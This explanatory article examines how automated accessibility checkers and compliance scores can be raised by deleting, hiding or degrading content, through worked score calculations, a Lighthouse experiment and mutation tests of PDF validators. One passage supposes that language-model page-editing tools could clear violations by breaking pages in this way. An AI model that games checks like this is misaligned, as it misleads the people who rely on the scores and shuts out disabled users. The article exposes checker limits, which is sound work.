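# When removing content raises the score: how automated compliance checkers are gamed by deletion

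## How a compliance score is computed and when deletion raises it

An automated checker is software that tests an item against fixed rules and reports faults or a score without human judgement. Each fault it reports is called a violation. Organisations run checkers on web pages, documents, course materials, computer programs and language models, mostly because they have too much material to inspect by hand. A compliance score is a number calculated from the checker's results that managers, regulators or customers take as a measure of how well the item meets a standard.

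A compliance score usually reflects the faults in whatever material the checker finds. The material's owner can therefore raise the score by fixing the faulty material, and often just as well by removing it. A deletion shortcut is a way of raising the score by removing, hiding or degrading material without serving the goal behind the standard. Whether the shortcut works, and whether it works better than fixing the faults, depends mostly on how the score is calculated from them.

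### An image without a description

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that uses the underlying structure of a page or document to read it aloud or send it to a braille display. A picture has no text to read, so page authors add alt text, a written description that the screen reader can use instead. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the technical standard that most accessibility laws and checkers refer to, require this. They are published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2020), an early draft of that version, states its requirements as "success criteria", which are testable and do not depend on any one technology. Criterion 1.1.1, as worded in Passiro's *WCAG 2.2 Checklist*, requires all non-text content to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose".

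Rocket Validator, which sells checking software, gives an example of a failure: a line of code that puts the image chart-q3-revenue.png on a page without alt text. A sighted visitor sees a chart of third-quarter revenue, but a screen reader user may hear only the file name, or only that there is an image, and gets none of the figures.

If a checker tests only for the presence of alt text, an author can clear a violation for a chart without it in any of four ways: describing what the chart shows, deleting the chart, marking it so that screen readers skip it, or using the file name as its alt text. Only the description helps a person who could not read the chart. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), part of a survey that crawls 17 million sites a month, found that about 8.5% of alt texts end in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because authoring software inserts the file name automatically.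 Another 13–14% of images had no alt attribute, and 30% had an empty one, which is correct for decorative images but not for a revenue chart.

Checkers have trouble with this because usefulness is hard to test by rule. *Understanding Your AccessibilityChecker.org Score* explains that the tool detects whether alt text exists, but a person has to judge whether it helps. The tool takes ten points off the score while such manual checks remain open. HTTP Archive cites a comparison of popular tools in which each detected less than half of the accessibility errors, and Stanford University's *Automated Test* puts the share at about 30%. On either figure, the score leaves out most of the barriers that keep disabled people from using a page. The score is a proxy, a measurement used in place of a goal that nobody can measure directly.

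### Goodhart's law and the variants that fit deletion

Goodhart's law, in its broad modern sense, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems gain by improving it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original version, from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, which states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces the common wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

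The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a law similar to Goodhart's, arguably before Goodhart did. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts and the more it distorts the processes it monitors. In *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, Chan argues that Goodhart's law concerns the value of the measure, while Campbell's concerns the social pressure that the measure creates. Deletion shortcuts involve both, because the raised score is a poorer guide to accessibility than it was, and someone has removed content, such as a chart, to raise it.

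To say more than that, one needs to know how the measure and the goal come apart. Manheim and Garrabrant set the problem up with a regulator, meaning whoever acts on the measure. The regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. They distinguish four ways in which this goes wrong:

- In the regressional variant the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones. No inexact metric escapes this.
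- In the extremal variant, selection pushes into unusual territory where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds.
- In the causal variant the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the two.
- In the adversarial variant another party, with goals of its own, breaks it.

Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss deletion, but two of their subtypes describe it well. One is "metric manipulation", a causal case in which somebody sets the metric directly and changes nothing else. Their example is a teacher who changes grades without teaching the pupils anything more. A site owner who deletes a page to improve the site's score does something similar.

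The other is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The regulator attaches a reward to the metric, so the agent wants a high M in addition to whatever it wanted before. The agent then looks for another cause of the metric that the regulator had treated as fixed, and changes it. With compliance scores, that cause is the amount of material. Whoever designed the score assumed that the pages would stay in place while their quality improved, but a team with a target to meet has no reason to share that assumption. *Don't Fall Into the "Accessibility Grade/Score" Trap*, a practitioner's newsletter essay that offers no data, says that in companies that rank teams by score, people start to ask which items they can silence.

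The extremal variant matters when nobody intends to game the score. Among ordinary web pages, those with fewer violations may well be more usable, but a blank page has no violations and is useless. A program that generates many candidate pages and keeps the one with the fewest violations can therefore drift towards blank pages.

Pure metric manipulation, such as changing a pupil's grade, leaves the pupil's learning unchanged, but deleting a chart leaves anyone who needed it worse off. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the metric too far does not help the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. The paper proves that which version holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal. That result does not carry over to a manager deleting content,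 but the terms do, and a deletion shortcut that removes needed material fits the strong version.

### Counting violations

WCAG does not define a compliance score. W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0*, a guide to auditing websites and other digital products, treats an overall score as optional, warns that such scores can mislead, and finds no single metric that is reliable, accurate and practical enough. Tool makers and their customers use scores anyway, because a single number fits on a dashboard. They can compute a score in several ways, and deleting content affects each one differently.

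The simplest compliance score is a count of violations, where lower is better. Suppose a document has v violations and a repair would leave u of them. Repairing the document lowers the count by v − u, and deleting it lowers the count by v. Deletion therefore always scores at least as well as repair, and better whenever the repair leaves any violations. Deleting a document with no violations leaves the count unchanged, so the score doesn't reflect the loss of good material.

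Dividing the number of issues by the number of pages gives a fairer comparison between large and small sites, but the accessibility consultant Groves points out that this ratio doesn't account for how complex each page is. A team can also lower the ratio by deleting its most complex pages, which tend to be the ones where people complete tasks.

### All-or-nothing rules and vacuous passes

WCAG conformance, by contrast, requires a site to satisfy every success criterion at a given level (A, AA or AAA, in rising order of strictness), according to W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Implementation Report*. A site can satisfy a criterion either by implementing it or by having no content to which it applies. The UK's Department for Education tells its staff, for example, that a website with no audio or video satisfies the criteria on audio and video because they do not apply.

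This is a vacuous pass, meaning that a rule counts as met because nothing is left for it to apply to. Logicians likewise accept any claim about every member of an empty set as true. As a definition of conformance, this is hard to fault, since a site without videos has none that exclude deaf people. The problem arises when a site had the content and removed it. If a site's only failure is a set of lectures without captions, it can conform either by captioning all of them or by taking them all down. Captioning half of them would help many students, but the site would still be non-conformant.

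The Department for Education explains that WCAG conformance applies to full pages and complete processes, so a team cannot claim that a page conforms except for an inaccessible data report embedded in it, or that a checkout conforms except for its payment step. But WCAG does not require the owner to keep the report, and the full page conforms once the report is removed.

The task force that wrote W3C's evaluation method knew that vacuous passes can inflate a score. In a message to the task force, Conway (2014), who ran an Australian accessibility consultancy, worried about reports that state how many criteria a site passes. She noted that static sites with no multimedia or forms pass the criteria for content they lack, which "makes them look superior in any scoring". Her firm kept the pass, as WCAG requires, and added a column reading "not present" so that clients could see why they had passed.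 Abou-Zahra (2014), a W3C staff member, confirmed in reply that "not present" is a type of pass. W3C still lets evaluators record it but does not require them to.

W3C used a stricter rule to test its own work. Before it could move version 2.2 forward, it had to show that websites could meet the new criteria. According to the W3C report, it counted only sites that had actively implemented each criterion, and required at least two. Vacuous passes would have been plentiful, but they would not have shown whether anyone could do what the criterion requires.

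### Averages, and the ten files

Many scores are averages over the items present. Cypress' *Accessibility score*, for instance, describes a percentage that the company's testing software averages over all the snapshots of an application it captures in a test run. The software scores each snapshot by its ratio of passing to failing checks and weights the results by severity. Universities that score the files in a course also average over the files present.

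Consider ten files. Eight score 100 and two, perhaps scanned book chapters that a screen reader cannot read, score 20. Their average is 84.

| Change | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 840 / 10 | 84.0 |
| Repair one poor file to 90 | 910 / 10 | 91.0 |
| Delete one poor file | 820 / 9 | 91.1 |
| Repair one poor file to 100 | 920 / 10 | 92.0 |
| Repair both poor files to 90 | 980 / 10 | 98.0 |
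| Delete both poor files | 800 / 8 | 100.0 |

Repairing an unreadable scan so that it scores 90 may take an afternoon, and it makes a chapter available to students who could not read it before. Deleting the scan takes seconds and raises the overall score by a tenth of a point more than that repair, but leaves every student without the chapter. A perfect repair raises the score by 0.9 of a point more than deletion, which still achieves nearly nine-tenths of the gain from a perfect repair.

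To state the general condition, let n be the number of items, A the average score of all items except the poor one, and r the score the poor one would reach after repair.

Average after deletion: A

Average after repair: ((n − 1)A + r) / n

Difference: A − ((n − 1)A + r) / n = (A − r) / n

Under a plain average, deleting an item gives a higher score than repairing it exactly when the repaired item's score, r, would be below the average of the other items, A. In the example, the other nine files average 91.1, so deleting the tenth gives a higher score than repairing it to 90 but a lower score than repairing it to 92.

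The item's present score determines whether deletion beats doing nothing (it does if the item now scores below A), but not whether deletion beats repair. A file at 20 and a file at 60 must both score above A after repair for repair to raise the overall score more than deletion would. Weighting the items does not remove the problem. A becomes the weighted average of the other items and the condition stays the same, although the size of the difference changes.

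The score a repaired file must reach to match the effect of deleting it depends on the quality of the other files. Once the first poor file is gone, the eight files beside the remaining one average 100, so even a flawless repair of that file can only raise the overall score as much as deleting it would. The temptation to delete is therefore strongest in nearly compliant collections, where the last few faulty items are often the old or awkward ones that take the most work to fix.

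Averages have one advantage over counts, which is that deleting an item that scores above the average lowers the overall score. This discourages deleting good material, but deleting poor material still raises the score, even when people depend on it.

The same condition helps explain an argument inside the W3C task force about scores that give the percentage of criteria met. One commenter proposed leaving criteria with no matching content out of the calculation. Detlev Fischer, a German accessibility tester whose objection appears in Abou-Zahra (2014), correctly replied that a plain site would then score worse than an elaborate one with the same violations. Suppose a standard has 50 rules and two sites each break five of them. Twenty of the rules apply to the plain site and 40 to the elaborate one. If absent content counts as a pass, both sites score 45 out of 50, or 90%. If inapplicable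 rules are left out, the plain site scores 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the elaborate one scores 35 out of 40, or 87.5%.

But Fischer's preferred convention, which counts absent content as passes, is easier to game by deletion. Suppose the rich site addresses one of its five failures, and the content concerned falls under that rule alone. If absent content counts as a pass, deleting the content and repairing it both give 46 out of 50. If inapplicable rules are left out, repair gives 36 out of 40, or 90%, and deletion gives 35 out of 39, or 89.7%. Repair scores slightly higher because it keeps the rule in the average at 100%, while deletion removes it. Fischer's convention therefore compares different sites more fairly but is worse for tracking one site over time, so neither convention suits both uses.

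### Deleting, hiding and degrading

Deleting an item removes it for everyone. The loss is at least noticeable, since sighted colleagues will also ask about a missing chart.

Hiding content is less noticeable than deleting it, because the material stays on the page for some visitors but leaves the scope of the checker's rule. Accessibility rules often apply only to elements that are both visible and present in the accessibility tree, the version of the page's structure that a browser passes to screen readers and similar tools. *ACT Rules Test Case Design*, the ACT Rules Community Group's guide for people who write such rules, lists being visible but absent from the tree as one way an element can fall outside a rule of this kind. A single attribute in the page's code, aria-hidden, can remove an element from the tree. A chart hidden this way stays on screen and the checker reports nothing, but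 the screen reader users whom the rule protects can no longer find it. HTTP Archive found the attribute on about 66% of websites. Most of that use may be proper, because hiding decorative and duplicate elements spares listeners a lot of noise, and the figure doesn't distinguish these elements from content such as charts. Whole pages can also be left out of a score. If the score averages the snapshots from a test run, a page that the run never opens doesn't count towards it.

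Degrading an item keeps it within the rule's scope but changes it so that the checker reports no problem, even though the item now works worse or not at all. This is possible because rules test only parts of a requirement. W3C gives the example of a rule that checks whether a data table cell has a header but not whether the header is valid. Someone who fills the empty headers with an arbitrary word will pass, and a screen reader may then announce that word with every figure in the column.

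Hiding an item affects the score the same way as deleting it, because both remove the item from the average. Someone who looked only at the score would rather degrade a file than delete it, because a degraded file stays in the average and may score 100 without really being fixed. In the ten-file example, degrading the file would bring the average to 92.0 if it then scored 100, while deleting it would bring the average to 91.1.

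### Telling pruning from loss

Many deletions are useful. If one of the two poor files is a superseded timetable that nobody opens, removing it harms no one and makes the current timetable easier to find. The average rises to 91.1 whether the deleted file is that timetable or a set chapter. No refinement of the checker can distinguish the two cases, because the score depends only on the nine remaining files, which are identical in both.

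The difference depends on facts about the missing file that someone must have recorded: that it existed, what it was for, whether an equivalent is available elsewhere in a form disabled readers can use, whether some task now fails without it, and who was using it. W3C's evaluation method already covers a few of these for other reasons. Evaluators have to follow complete processes, such as a purchase from basket to confirmation, and an earlier record of those steps would show whether one has disappeared. They may also keep copies of the pages they evaluated in case of a dispute, and comparing these with the current site shows what has been removed. A content inventory, which lists the required items or functions before scoring, would show more directly whether any of them are missing.

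Usage figures are the evidence that people usually consult first, and they need the most careful interpretation. Server logs record how often visitors requested a file, but not normally whether a visitor was using a screen reader. Inaccessible files also get fewer requests because blind students do not keep opening a scan that their software cannot read, so the file that most needs repair can look like one they do not want. Some files, such as an evacuation plan or an exam appeal form, are rarely used but still necessary. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a file is not needed, but it is a reason to ask the people concerned whether they need it.

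## The inaccessible web page with a perfect Lighthouse score

Lighthouse is Google's free tool for auditing web pages. It comes with Chrome and scores a page from 0 to 100 in several categories, including accessibility. Its accessibility tests use some of the automated rules in axe-core, a library maintained by the software company Deque. The median page that HTTP Archive crawled in 2025 scored just over 85 for accessibility.

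In May 2019 the web developer Manuel Matuzović published an article about making a page as inaccessible as he could without losing its Lighthouse score of 100. He described the experiment again about two and a half years later in a talk, transcribed in Conffab's *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*. The idea came partly from another developer, Vadim Makeev, who had posted a line of code that used an image's file name as its alt text. Matuzović wanted to see how much further he could go.

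### Shutting out one group of users after another

He started with a page that almost anyone could use. It had a heading, a link, a little text and a short form, written in plain HTML with no styling or scripts.

He first put the "hidden" attribute on the body of the page, which blanks it for everyone. He said he could have stopped there and kept the perfect score, but he didn't run that test in the talk because he thought it was too easy. Instead, he brought the content back with a style sheet, then made the styling depend on a script. The page would be empty for visitors whose browser failed to load the script, but Lighthouse gave it a score of 100.

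Matuzović next shut out screen reader users. Because the rules forbid aria-hidden on the body of a page, he wrapped all the content in a container and put the attribute on that. This removed the whole page from the accessibility tree, and the score fell to 95. The error message concerned a side effect, which was that keyboard users could still reach a link, form fields and a button inside the hidden container. He replaced the link with text that a script turned into a link when clicked, and the fields and button with generic boxes styled to look like them. The score returned to 100. He said that a short script making the real controls unreachable by keyboard would also have worked.

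The page was worse with a score of 100 than it had been with 95. Screen reader users still couldn't access any of it, and now the controls only looked like real ones. Removing aria-hidden would have cleared the same violation and made the page available to those users again, but the score would have been the same. A program that edits pages until the violations disappear, as some language-model tools do, could make either fix.

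To exclude keyboard users, he removed the outline that shows which control is active, then added a script that cancelled every key press. The script also stopped people from enlarging the page with the keyboard. To exclude mouse users, he hid the cursor and disabled clicking. The score stayed at 100 both times. While preparing the talk, he took another developer's suggestion and stopped visitors from selecting the text and copying it somewhere more readable.

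Some people with low vision use the high-contrast mode in Windows, which replaces a site's colours with a few strongly contrasting ones. Matuzović added a rule that made the text the same colour as the background in that mode only, and the page still scored 100.

Sighted visitors could still read the page, though they could do nothing with it. He reduced the page's opacity to 3%, which made the text unreadable, but the score dropped to 94 because of insufficient contrast. He then used a different styling property, filter, first to blur the page and then to fade it to the same 3%. Both versions scored 100. Finally, he encoded every character in the source code so that technically minded visitors couldn't easily read the text there either.

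The changes differ in what they did to the content, and the score survived them for different reasons.

| Change | Kind of change | Why it left no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Container marked aria-hidden | Hides content from screen readers | The ban covers the page body, not a container just inside it |
| Link, fields and button replaced by imitations | Degrades content | The rule on hidden content no longer found controls that take keyboard focus |
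| Outline and cursor removed, keys and clicks cancelled | Other damage: the content stays but stops working | No scored audit tests whether a key press or click does anything |
| Text matched to the background in high-contrast mode | Hides content from sight | The test ran in ordinary colours |
| Page faded with the filter property | Hides content from sight | The contrast rule took no account of that property |

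Only the last of these looks like a bug. Matuzović reported it to the maintainers of axe-core, who said they would look into it, although filters are harder to handle than ordinary opacity. Fixing it would not make the page usable with a mouse or keyboard.

He chose Lighthouse because it was well known and, in 2019, the least strict tool. Others caught only slightly more. Deque's browser extension reported only that the page had no way to skip repeated content, so he added a skip link that led nowhere, which cleared the error. WAVE, another popular checker, reported the broken link, so he pointed the link at itself. After that, all three tools passed the page.

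Nobody would build this page in earnest, and the experiment doesn't measure how often real sites earn high scores while excluding people. Some of the techniques it uses are common, though. HTTP Archive found that 67% of sites remove the default focus outline, up 14% on the year before. This is harmless if the site provides a visible replacement, but many may not.

### How Lighthouse calculates the score

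Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse accessibility score* describes the score as a weighted average of audits, each of which tests one rule across the whole page and either passes or fails. If one button lacks a name that a screen reader can speak, the page gets no credit for the audit on button names, even if every other button has one.

The weights follow Deque's ratings of how badly each fault affects users. In the configuration file for Lighthouse 13.3.0, Google gives a weight of 10 to most of the critical faults, 7 to serious ones and 3 to moderate ones. Experimental audits and ten manual checks don't affect the score. The manual checks include whether the keyboard can reach every control and whether keyboard focus gets trapped in one. Most of the barriers that Matuzović created for keyboard users are covered by those ten checks.

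An audit may also have nothing to test. Oncrawl's *Accessibility Lens*, the help page for a tool that reports Lighthouse results, gives the example of an image audit on a page without images, and explains that such an audit drops out of the calculation. Unlighthouse's *Lighthouse Accessibility Audit Guide* writes the formula out:

Score = 100 × (weight of audits passed) / (weight of audits that apply)

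So a vacuous pass earns no points in Lighthouse, because the tool drops the audit from both the numerator and the denominator of the score. But DebugBear's *Understanding Lighthouse Accessibility Audit Reports* (2023) warns that the score may still change when an audit that used to apply no longer does.

In the extreme case, no audit in a category applies. In a request on Lighthouse's issue tracker, reproduced in Lightrun's *If all audits in a category are `not applicable`*, a developer complained that such a category scored 0. The developer thought 100 would also be wrong, since the site had done nothing right, and proposed showing "N/A". By January 2020 the maintainers had agreed on a design. Some accessibility audits would probably still apply to a blank page, because it can have a title and a declared language. If those pass and nothing else applies, the page scores 100, which fits what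 Matuzović said about his hidden page.

### Nine images repaired and one deleted

Suppose a page has ten informative images, none with alt text, and seven other audits apply to it. The page passes six of these (weights in brackets): the page title (7), the declared language (7), the validity of that language (7), link names (7), heading order (3) and the main landmark, which marks where the main content is (3). It fails colour contrast (7). The page therefore earns 34 out of 41 on these seven audits. The image audit adds 10 to the total weight whenever it applies.

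| State of the ten images | Image audit | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None described | Fails | 34 / 51 | 67 |
| Nine described, one not | Fails | 34 / 51 | 67 |
| Nine described, the tenth deleted | Passes | 44 / 51 | 86 |
| All ten described | Passes | 44 / 51 | 86 |
| All ten deleted | Does not apply | 34 / 41 | 83 |

Describing nine of the ten images helps a blind visitor a good deal but adds nothing to the score. Describing the tenth then adds all 19 points, and so does deleting it. The tenth may well be a complicated chart, since people tend to leave the hardest image until last, and such a chart takes far more work to describe than to delete.

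Deleting all ten images scores three points lower than describing them. The condition for averages applies here too. A repaired audit always scores 100, which can't be below the average of the other audits, so removing every image never raises the Lighthouse score more than repairing every image. The two score the same when everything else on the page passes. If the owner fixed the contrast, the page would score 100 with either ten described images or none.

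Lighthouse's formula is therefore safer than a plain count of violations in one respect, because wholesale deletion never scores higher than full repair. But within each audit, one missing description lowers the score as much as ten, so partial repair doesn't raise the score and the last faulty item counts for far more than it should.

### Decorative and hidden markup

The page can also pass the image audit with the tenth image still on screen. The audit cannot detect whether an image matters, so it accepts the empty alt attribute that makes screen readers skip decorative images. Giving all ten images an empty alt attribute would bring the example page's score to 86, three points higher than deleting them would, but a blind visitor would get as little from either version.

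The role "presentation" similarly removes an element's meaning from the accessibility tree. It has proper uses, such as on tables used only for layout, but on a real list it stops a screen reader from announcing that there is a list or how many items it has. HTTP Archive found the role on about 42% of pages and calls its growth concerning.

Lighthouse now has three audits that catch some misuse of this kind. The first, weighted 10, fails a page whose body has aria-hidden. The second, weighted 7, fails elements hidden this way if they contain controls a keyboard can still reach. This audit briefly lowered Matuzović's score to 95. The third, weighted 1, flags elements marked as presentational that browsers expose anyway because of another property, such as keyboard focus.

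All three detect contradictions in the code. An ordinary revenue chart takes no keyboard focus, so hiding it or marking it decorative creates no contradiction, and the page passes. Catching that would require judging what the chart is for. Groves, who built a checker called Tenon, wrote 25 separate tests for the WCAG criterion on text alternatives and still concluded that software could never fully test for it. His example is a photograph of a dog with the alt text "cat", which every tool passes.

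### How much the checkers find

Matuzović's page is an extreme case of checkers' failure to detect faults, which the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) had already measured. In 2017 its accessibility team built a page full of deliberate faults, which it jokingly called "the world's least accessible webpage", and ran various checkers on it. This is an informal kind of mutation testing, in which testers plant known faults to see how many a checker finds. *Improving the accessibility capability of government* (2023), a look back by the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), says the team already knew that the tools could test for only a small share of possible problems and wanted to prove it. HTTP Archive's figure, that each tool finds less than half of errors, comes from this comparison.

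That result is nine years old, and it depends on which faults the team chose to plant. A page with more missing alt attributes and fewer confusing instructions would have made every tool look better.

The best-known higher figure comes from a vendor, Deque (2021), which announced that its automated tests had found 57% of the issues in a sample of over 2,000 audits and 13,000 pages. People in the field usually quoted 20–30%. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* argues that the lower figure wrongly measures how many WCAG criteria a machine can test, rather than how many of the actual problems it finds. Counting problems gives more weight to faults that occur many times on a page, and some of these, such as poor contrast, are easy to detect automatically.

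Deque's point is reasonable if the question is how much of a repair team's list a tool can fill in. But its total included violations of a code syntax criterion that WCAG has since dropped. In *What Does X% of Issues Mean?*, Roselli (2022) describes an argument from a presentation slide that the share falls to about 31% without this criterion, close to the figure Deque wanted to replace. Deque (2022) later claimed over 80%, but that figure is for semi-automated testing, in which a person answers questions the software can't.

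A newer benchmark, from 2023, gives much lower numbers. *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility*, by the consultancy Equal Entry, reports that six commercial scanners each found between 4 and 11 of the 104 known issues on a reference site, or about 4% to 11%. Outsiders can't easily check the result because Equal Entry withheld the names of the tools. The test also covered only one site, and Equal Entry sells expert advice, so it has an interest in showing what scanners miss.

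These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The low ones come from pages that specialists built or chose as tests, and the high ones come from a vendor's count of faults on its customers' pages. Even by Deque's own figure of 57%, its automated tests missed more than four in ten of the problems in its sample.

### The toolmakers' reply

The people who make these tools mostly agree with this criticism. Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse 11.0* acknowledges that a score of 100 does not guarantee an accessible page. Since that version, Lighthouse has automatically opened its list of manual checks when a page passes every automated audit, so the developers most likely to think they have finished see what remains. Matuzović, who uses Lighthouse almost every day, told his audience that the real testing starts after a perfect score, first with a keyboard and a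 screen reader and then, if possible, with disabled people.

This is a good answer for a developer who reads the whole report, but it is less useful to a manager who sees only the score. The manual checks have no weight, so a page can score 100 even if nobody has done them. AccessibilityChecker.org at least makes the omission visible by deducting ten points.

The UK's monitors of public-sector websites do roughly what the toolmakers advise. *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps*, which covers 2022 to 2024, describes their simplified audits. The monitors choose the pages themselves, looking specifically for forms and PDFs, run Deque's axe on each page and then check by hand for common problems. They still tell organisations that these audits do not show every issue and encourage them to carry out a full audit.

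## PDF files that pass with text missing for screen readers

Matuzović had to add an attribute to his page's code to hide visible text from screen readers. This kind of hiding is easier to do and harder to notice in PDF files, which the UK's monitors specifically audit. A PDF stores the visible page separately from the structure that screen readers use, so text can be missing from the structure but still appear on the page.

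### The page and its tags

Wang, Cachola and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving the accessibility of scientific documents* that the PDF format exists to reproduce a document's printed appearance, not to make it accessible. A PDF page is a set of instructions for drawing letters and shapes in particular places. They don't identify a line of large type as a heading or give the reading order of two columns. An accessible PDF therefore also has a tag tree of labelled elements such as headings, paragraphs, lists, tables and figures. These elements refer to numbered pieces of content on the page, and a screen reader reads the tree in order.

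Authors leave page numbers, ornamental lines and similar material out of the tag tree by marking them as "artifacts", which screen readers skip. Everything else needs a tag. If a heading loses its tag, the page looks the same, so sighted colleagues are unlikely to notice. But a blind reader may never hear the heading, and can't jump to it to find the section.

PDF/UA (Universal Accessibility) is the international standard for accessible PDFs. People who work with it usually call an automated PDF checker a validator.

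### Planting faults in clean files

Mutation testing began as a way to evaluate software tests. Programmers make a small change to a working program, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and run the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. The tests detect the mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise the mutant survives, and the tests may have a gap at that point. Some mutants survive only because the change doesn't affect what the program does, so testers have to confirm that the change is a real fault before they count a survivor against the tests.

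Jain (2026), in *PDFa11yMut*, applied the method to three validators: PAC, which is free, the checker built into Adobe Acrobat, and veraPDF, which is open source. Jain began with five PDFs that all three passed and planted one fault at a time, using five kinds:

- swapping two neighbouring elements, so that a screen reader might announce "wait for confirmation" before "submit the form"
- removing an element, such as a heading, from the tag structure but leaving it on the page
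- changing a heading's level, so that the outline jumps from level 1 to level 3
- making two tags refer to each other's text
- reversing the pieces of text inside a single element.

Planting each of five kinds of fault in each of five files would have made 25 mutants, but one file had no suitable target for two of the faults, which left 23. Before running the validators, Jain confirmed that every mutant still opened, had the same number of pages and looked the same as the original, and that its tag structure had only the intended change. A validator got credit only for reporting a failure that matched the planted fault, not for flagging something for a person to check.

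| Planted fault | Mutants | PAC | Acrobat | veraPDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring elements swapped | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Element removed from the tags | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong heading level | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tags refer to each other's text | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Text reversed inside an element | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 23 | 4 (17%) | 5 (22%) | 5 (22%) |

All three validators found every heading-level fault and almost nothing else. None flagged any of the five files with an element missing from the tags, so these files got results as clean as the original's, even though each was worse for screen reader users.

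The one other detection is doubtful. In one file, where two list items had exchanged their text, Acrobat reported two list-related failures, veraPDF reported four, and PAC reported none. These failures concerned how the list was built, which exchanging two items' text should not affect, and the same change in the other four files triggered nothing. Validators often disagree. Kosovac (2025), in *Understanding PDF/UA Validation Results*, ran four of them on 155 reference files and got a mixture of matching, partly matching and different results. Jain left the list case out of a larger study because the original pair of files and the full record of the changes were no longer available. Without it, each validator found only the four heading faults.

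### Nine files and ten kinds of fault

The larger study, also called *PDFa11yMut* (Jain, 2026), applied ten kinds of fault to nine files from a public set of reference documents, which produced 69 usable mutants. Five of the ten kinds break rules that software can test, such as the requirements that a figure has alt text and that the file declares its language. PAC and veraPDF found all 30 of these faults, and Acrobat found 26. The other 39 mutants had faults of order, association, duplication or omission, and no validator reported any of them.

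PAC's overall detection rate would be 43% in this study, compared with 17% in the smaller one, although Jain used the same version of the software in both. The difference comes from the choice of faults, which is why Jain doesn't give an overall rate for the larger study. The 17% needs the same caution. The results for each kind of fault are more informative.

All three validators flagged missing alt text in all seven files tested for it, but none flagged an omitted element in any of the nine files tested for that. An author can clear the alt-text violation by describing the figure. Removing the figure from the tag structure would probably clear it too, because the rule would have no figure to check and the validators did not report omissions. Jain tested the two faults separately, so nobody has yet shown that this shortcut works.

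Acrobat requested a manual check on all 15 files with swapped elements or reversed text. It also made two such requests for each clean original in the smaller study, so a request doesn't show that it detected a problem. Jain recorded no request related to an omitted element.

Neither study involved disabled readers. In the closest substitute, one observer used NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, to listen to nine selected pairs of original and altered files, and noticed a difference in eight. In one of those, NVDA announced a duplicated list item twice. The pair that sounded the same differed only in the declared language, a fault that every validator had flagged in all eight files where Jain planted it. This is a single observation, but it suggests that a listener may not notice every fault a validator finds.

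Both studies are small and have one author, and planted faults can't show how often real PDFs lose text from their tags. Jain also did not release the files from the smaller study, so outsiders can't rerun it. But the small samples matter less for the omissions than they would in a survey, because a validator applies the same rules every time, and testing more files will not change the result if it has no rule for a fault.

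Tafreshipour and colleagues had already used mutation testing on web checkers with Ma11y, a framework they published in 2024. According to Jain, Ma11y has 25 ways of breaking an accessibility principle in a page's code. The team applied these to real websites and used an automated oracle, a program that decides whether a checker has detected the planted fault. The checkers missed nearly half of the faults. They did better than the PDF validators in Jain's smaller study, but the two sets of faults are too different for a fair comparison. Both projects show that planting faults is a practical way to test a checker, and planted deletions could test any compliance score in the same way.

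### What software can test and what needs a person

Software can test only some of PDF/UA's requirements, which partly explains these results. *The Matterhorn Protocol 1.02* (PDF Association, 2014), from an industry body, lists every way a file can fail PDF/UA, with 136 failure conditions grouped into 31 checkpoints. The association's table *Matterhorn Protocol checks* marks conditions "machine" if software can test them and "human" if a person has to.

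One of the conditions that a person must check is whether an author has marked real content as an artifact. Software can detect the marking but not whether the text matters to a reader, so it can't distinguish "Page 4" from "Applications close on 14 March".

A validator can miss a planted fault without being defective, because some faults can be found only by reading the text. A list with two items in the wrong order, for example, is still a correctly built list. veraPDF's documentation, which Jain cites, says the tool makes only the checks that a machine can verify, and PAC's *Evaluating the results* warns that many checkpoints also need visual or manual inspection.

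Jain also counts omitted elements among the faults that can leave a file structurally legal, which is more debatable. Another condition covers content that has neither a tag nor an artifact marking, and PowerMapper's *PDF/UA-1*, a list of the rules in one company's checking software, includes an automated rule for it. A heading that has lost its tag seems to meet that condition. Perhaps the heading's text keeps its number on the page, and the validators check for the number without confirming that any tag still refers to it. If so, software could find such omissions by listing the numbered pieces of content and reporting those that no tag refers to.

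That test would not catch real text marked as an artifact, which can happen without any intention to deceive. *Towards More Accessible Scientific PDFs for People with Visual Impairments* (Schmitt-Koopmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes PAVE 2.0, a prototype that helps people tag PDFs. Its automatic step looks for elements such as headings, paragraphs and figures, and marks everything else as an artifact so that nothing on the page is left unmarked. If it overlooks a paragraph, the file passes the automated check for unmarked content but fails the check for real content marked as an artifact, which a person has to do. Users can correct this, but in a trial with 19 participants, some mistakenly marked the document's only figure as an artifact.

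### Checker results on real papers

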